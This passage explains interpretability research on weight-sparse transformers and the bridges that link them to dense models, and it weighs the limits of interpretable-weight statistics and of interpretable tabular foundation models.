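One way to limit the computation needed is to keep the dense model and train a sparse one alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. In an early test, Gao and colleagues changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A second test, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest using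 this method on narrow but important behaviours, such as deception, as this would take far less computation than explaining everything a model does.

### Readable parts and readable wholes

A seven-leaf credit tree fits on an index card, and reading it shows everything it can do. A sparse transformer has millions of connections and is harder to read in full. People can read the nine connections that close a quotation, but interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, and Gao and colleagues chose the three they examined in detail because those circuits looked simple. In the bracket circuit, the parts that matter have hundreds of further connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also found that some neurons stand for a single concept throughout the training data, while others don't, especially in circuits for harder tasks.

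*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers have an understandable role, far more than in dense models. It also reports that a large fraction of all the weights can be explained, but this counts zero weights as trivially interpretable. In a model where 999 of every 1,000 weights are zero, that second figure would be at least 99.9% even if nobody understood any of the nonzero weights. The result for nonzero weights is therefore the informative one, though understanding many weights separately is not enough to know what the network will do.

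Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, changed only the last layer of a tabular foundation model, so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training data. On 55 datasets, the modified model performed about as well as existing models of this type. A lender could use it to see how much each past borrower counted towards a decision. But the rest of the network determines which borrowers count as similar, and that part is as hard to interpret as before. The experiment shows that the final step can be made readable with little loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show that a readable model can replace the whole network.
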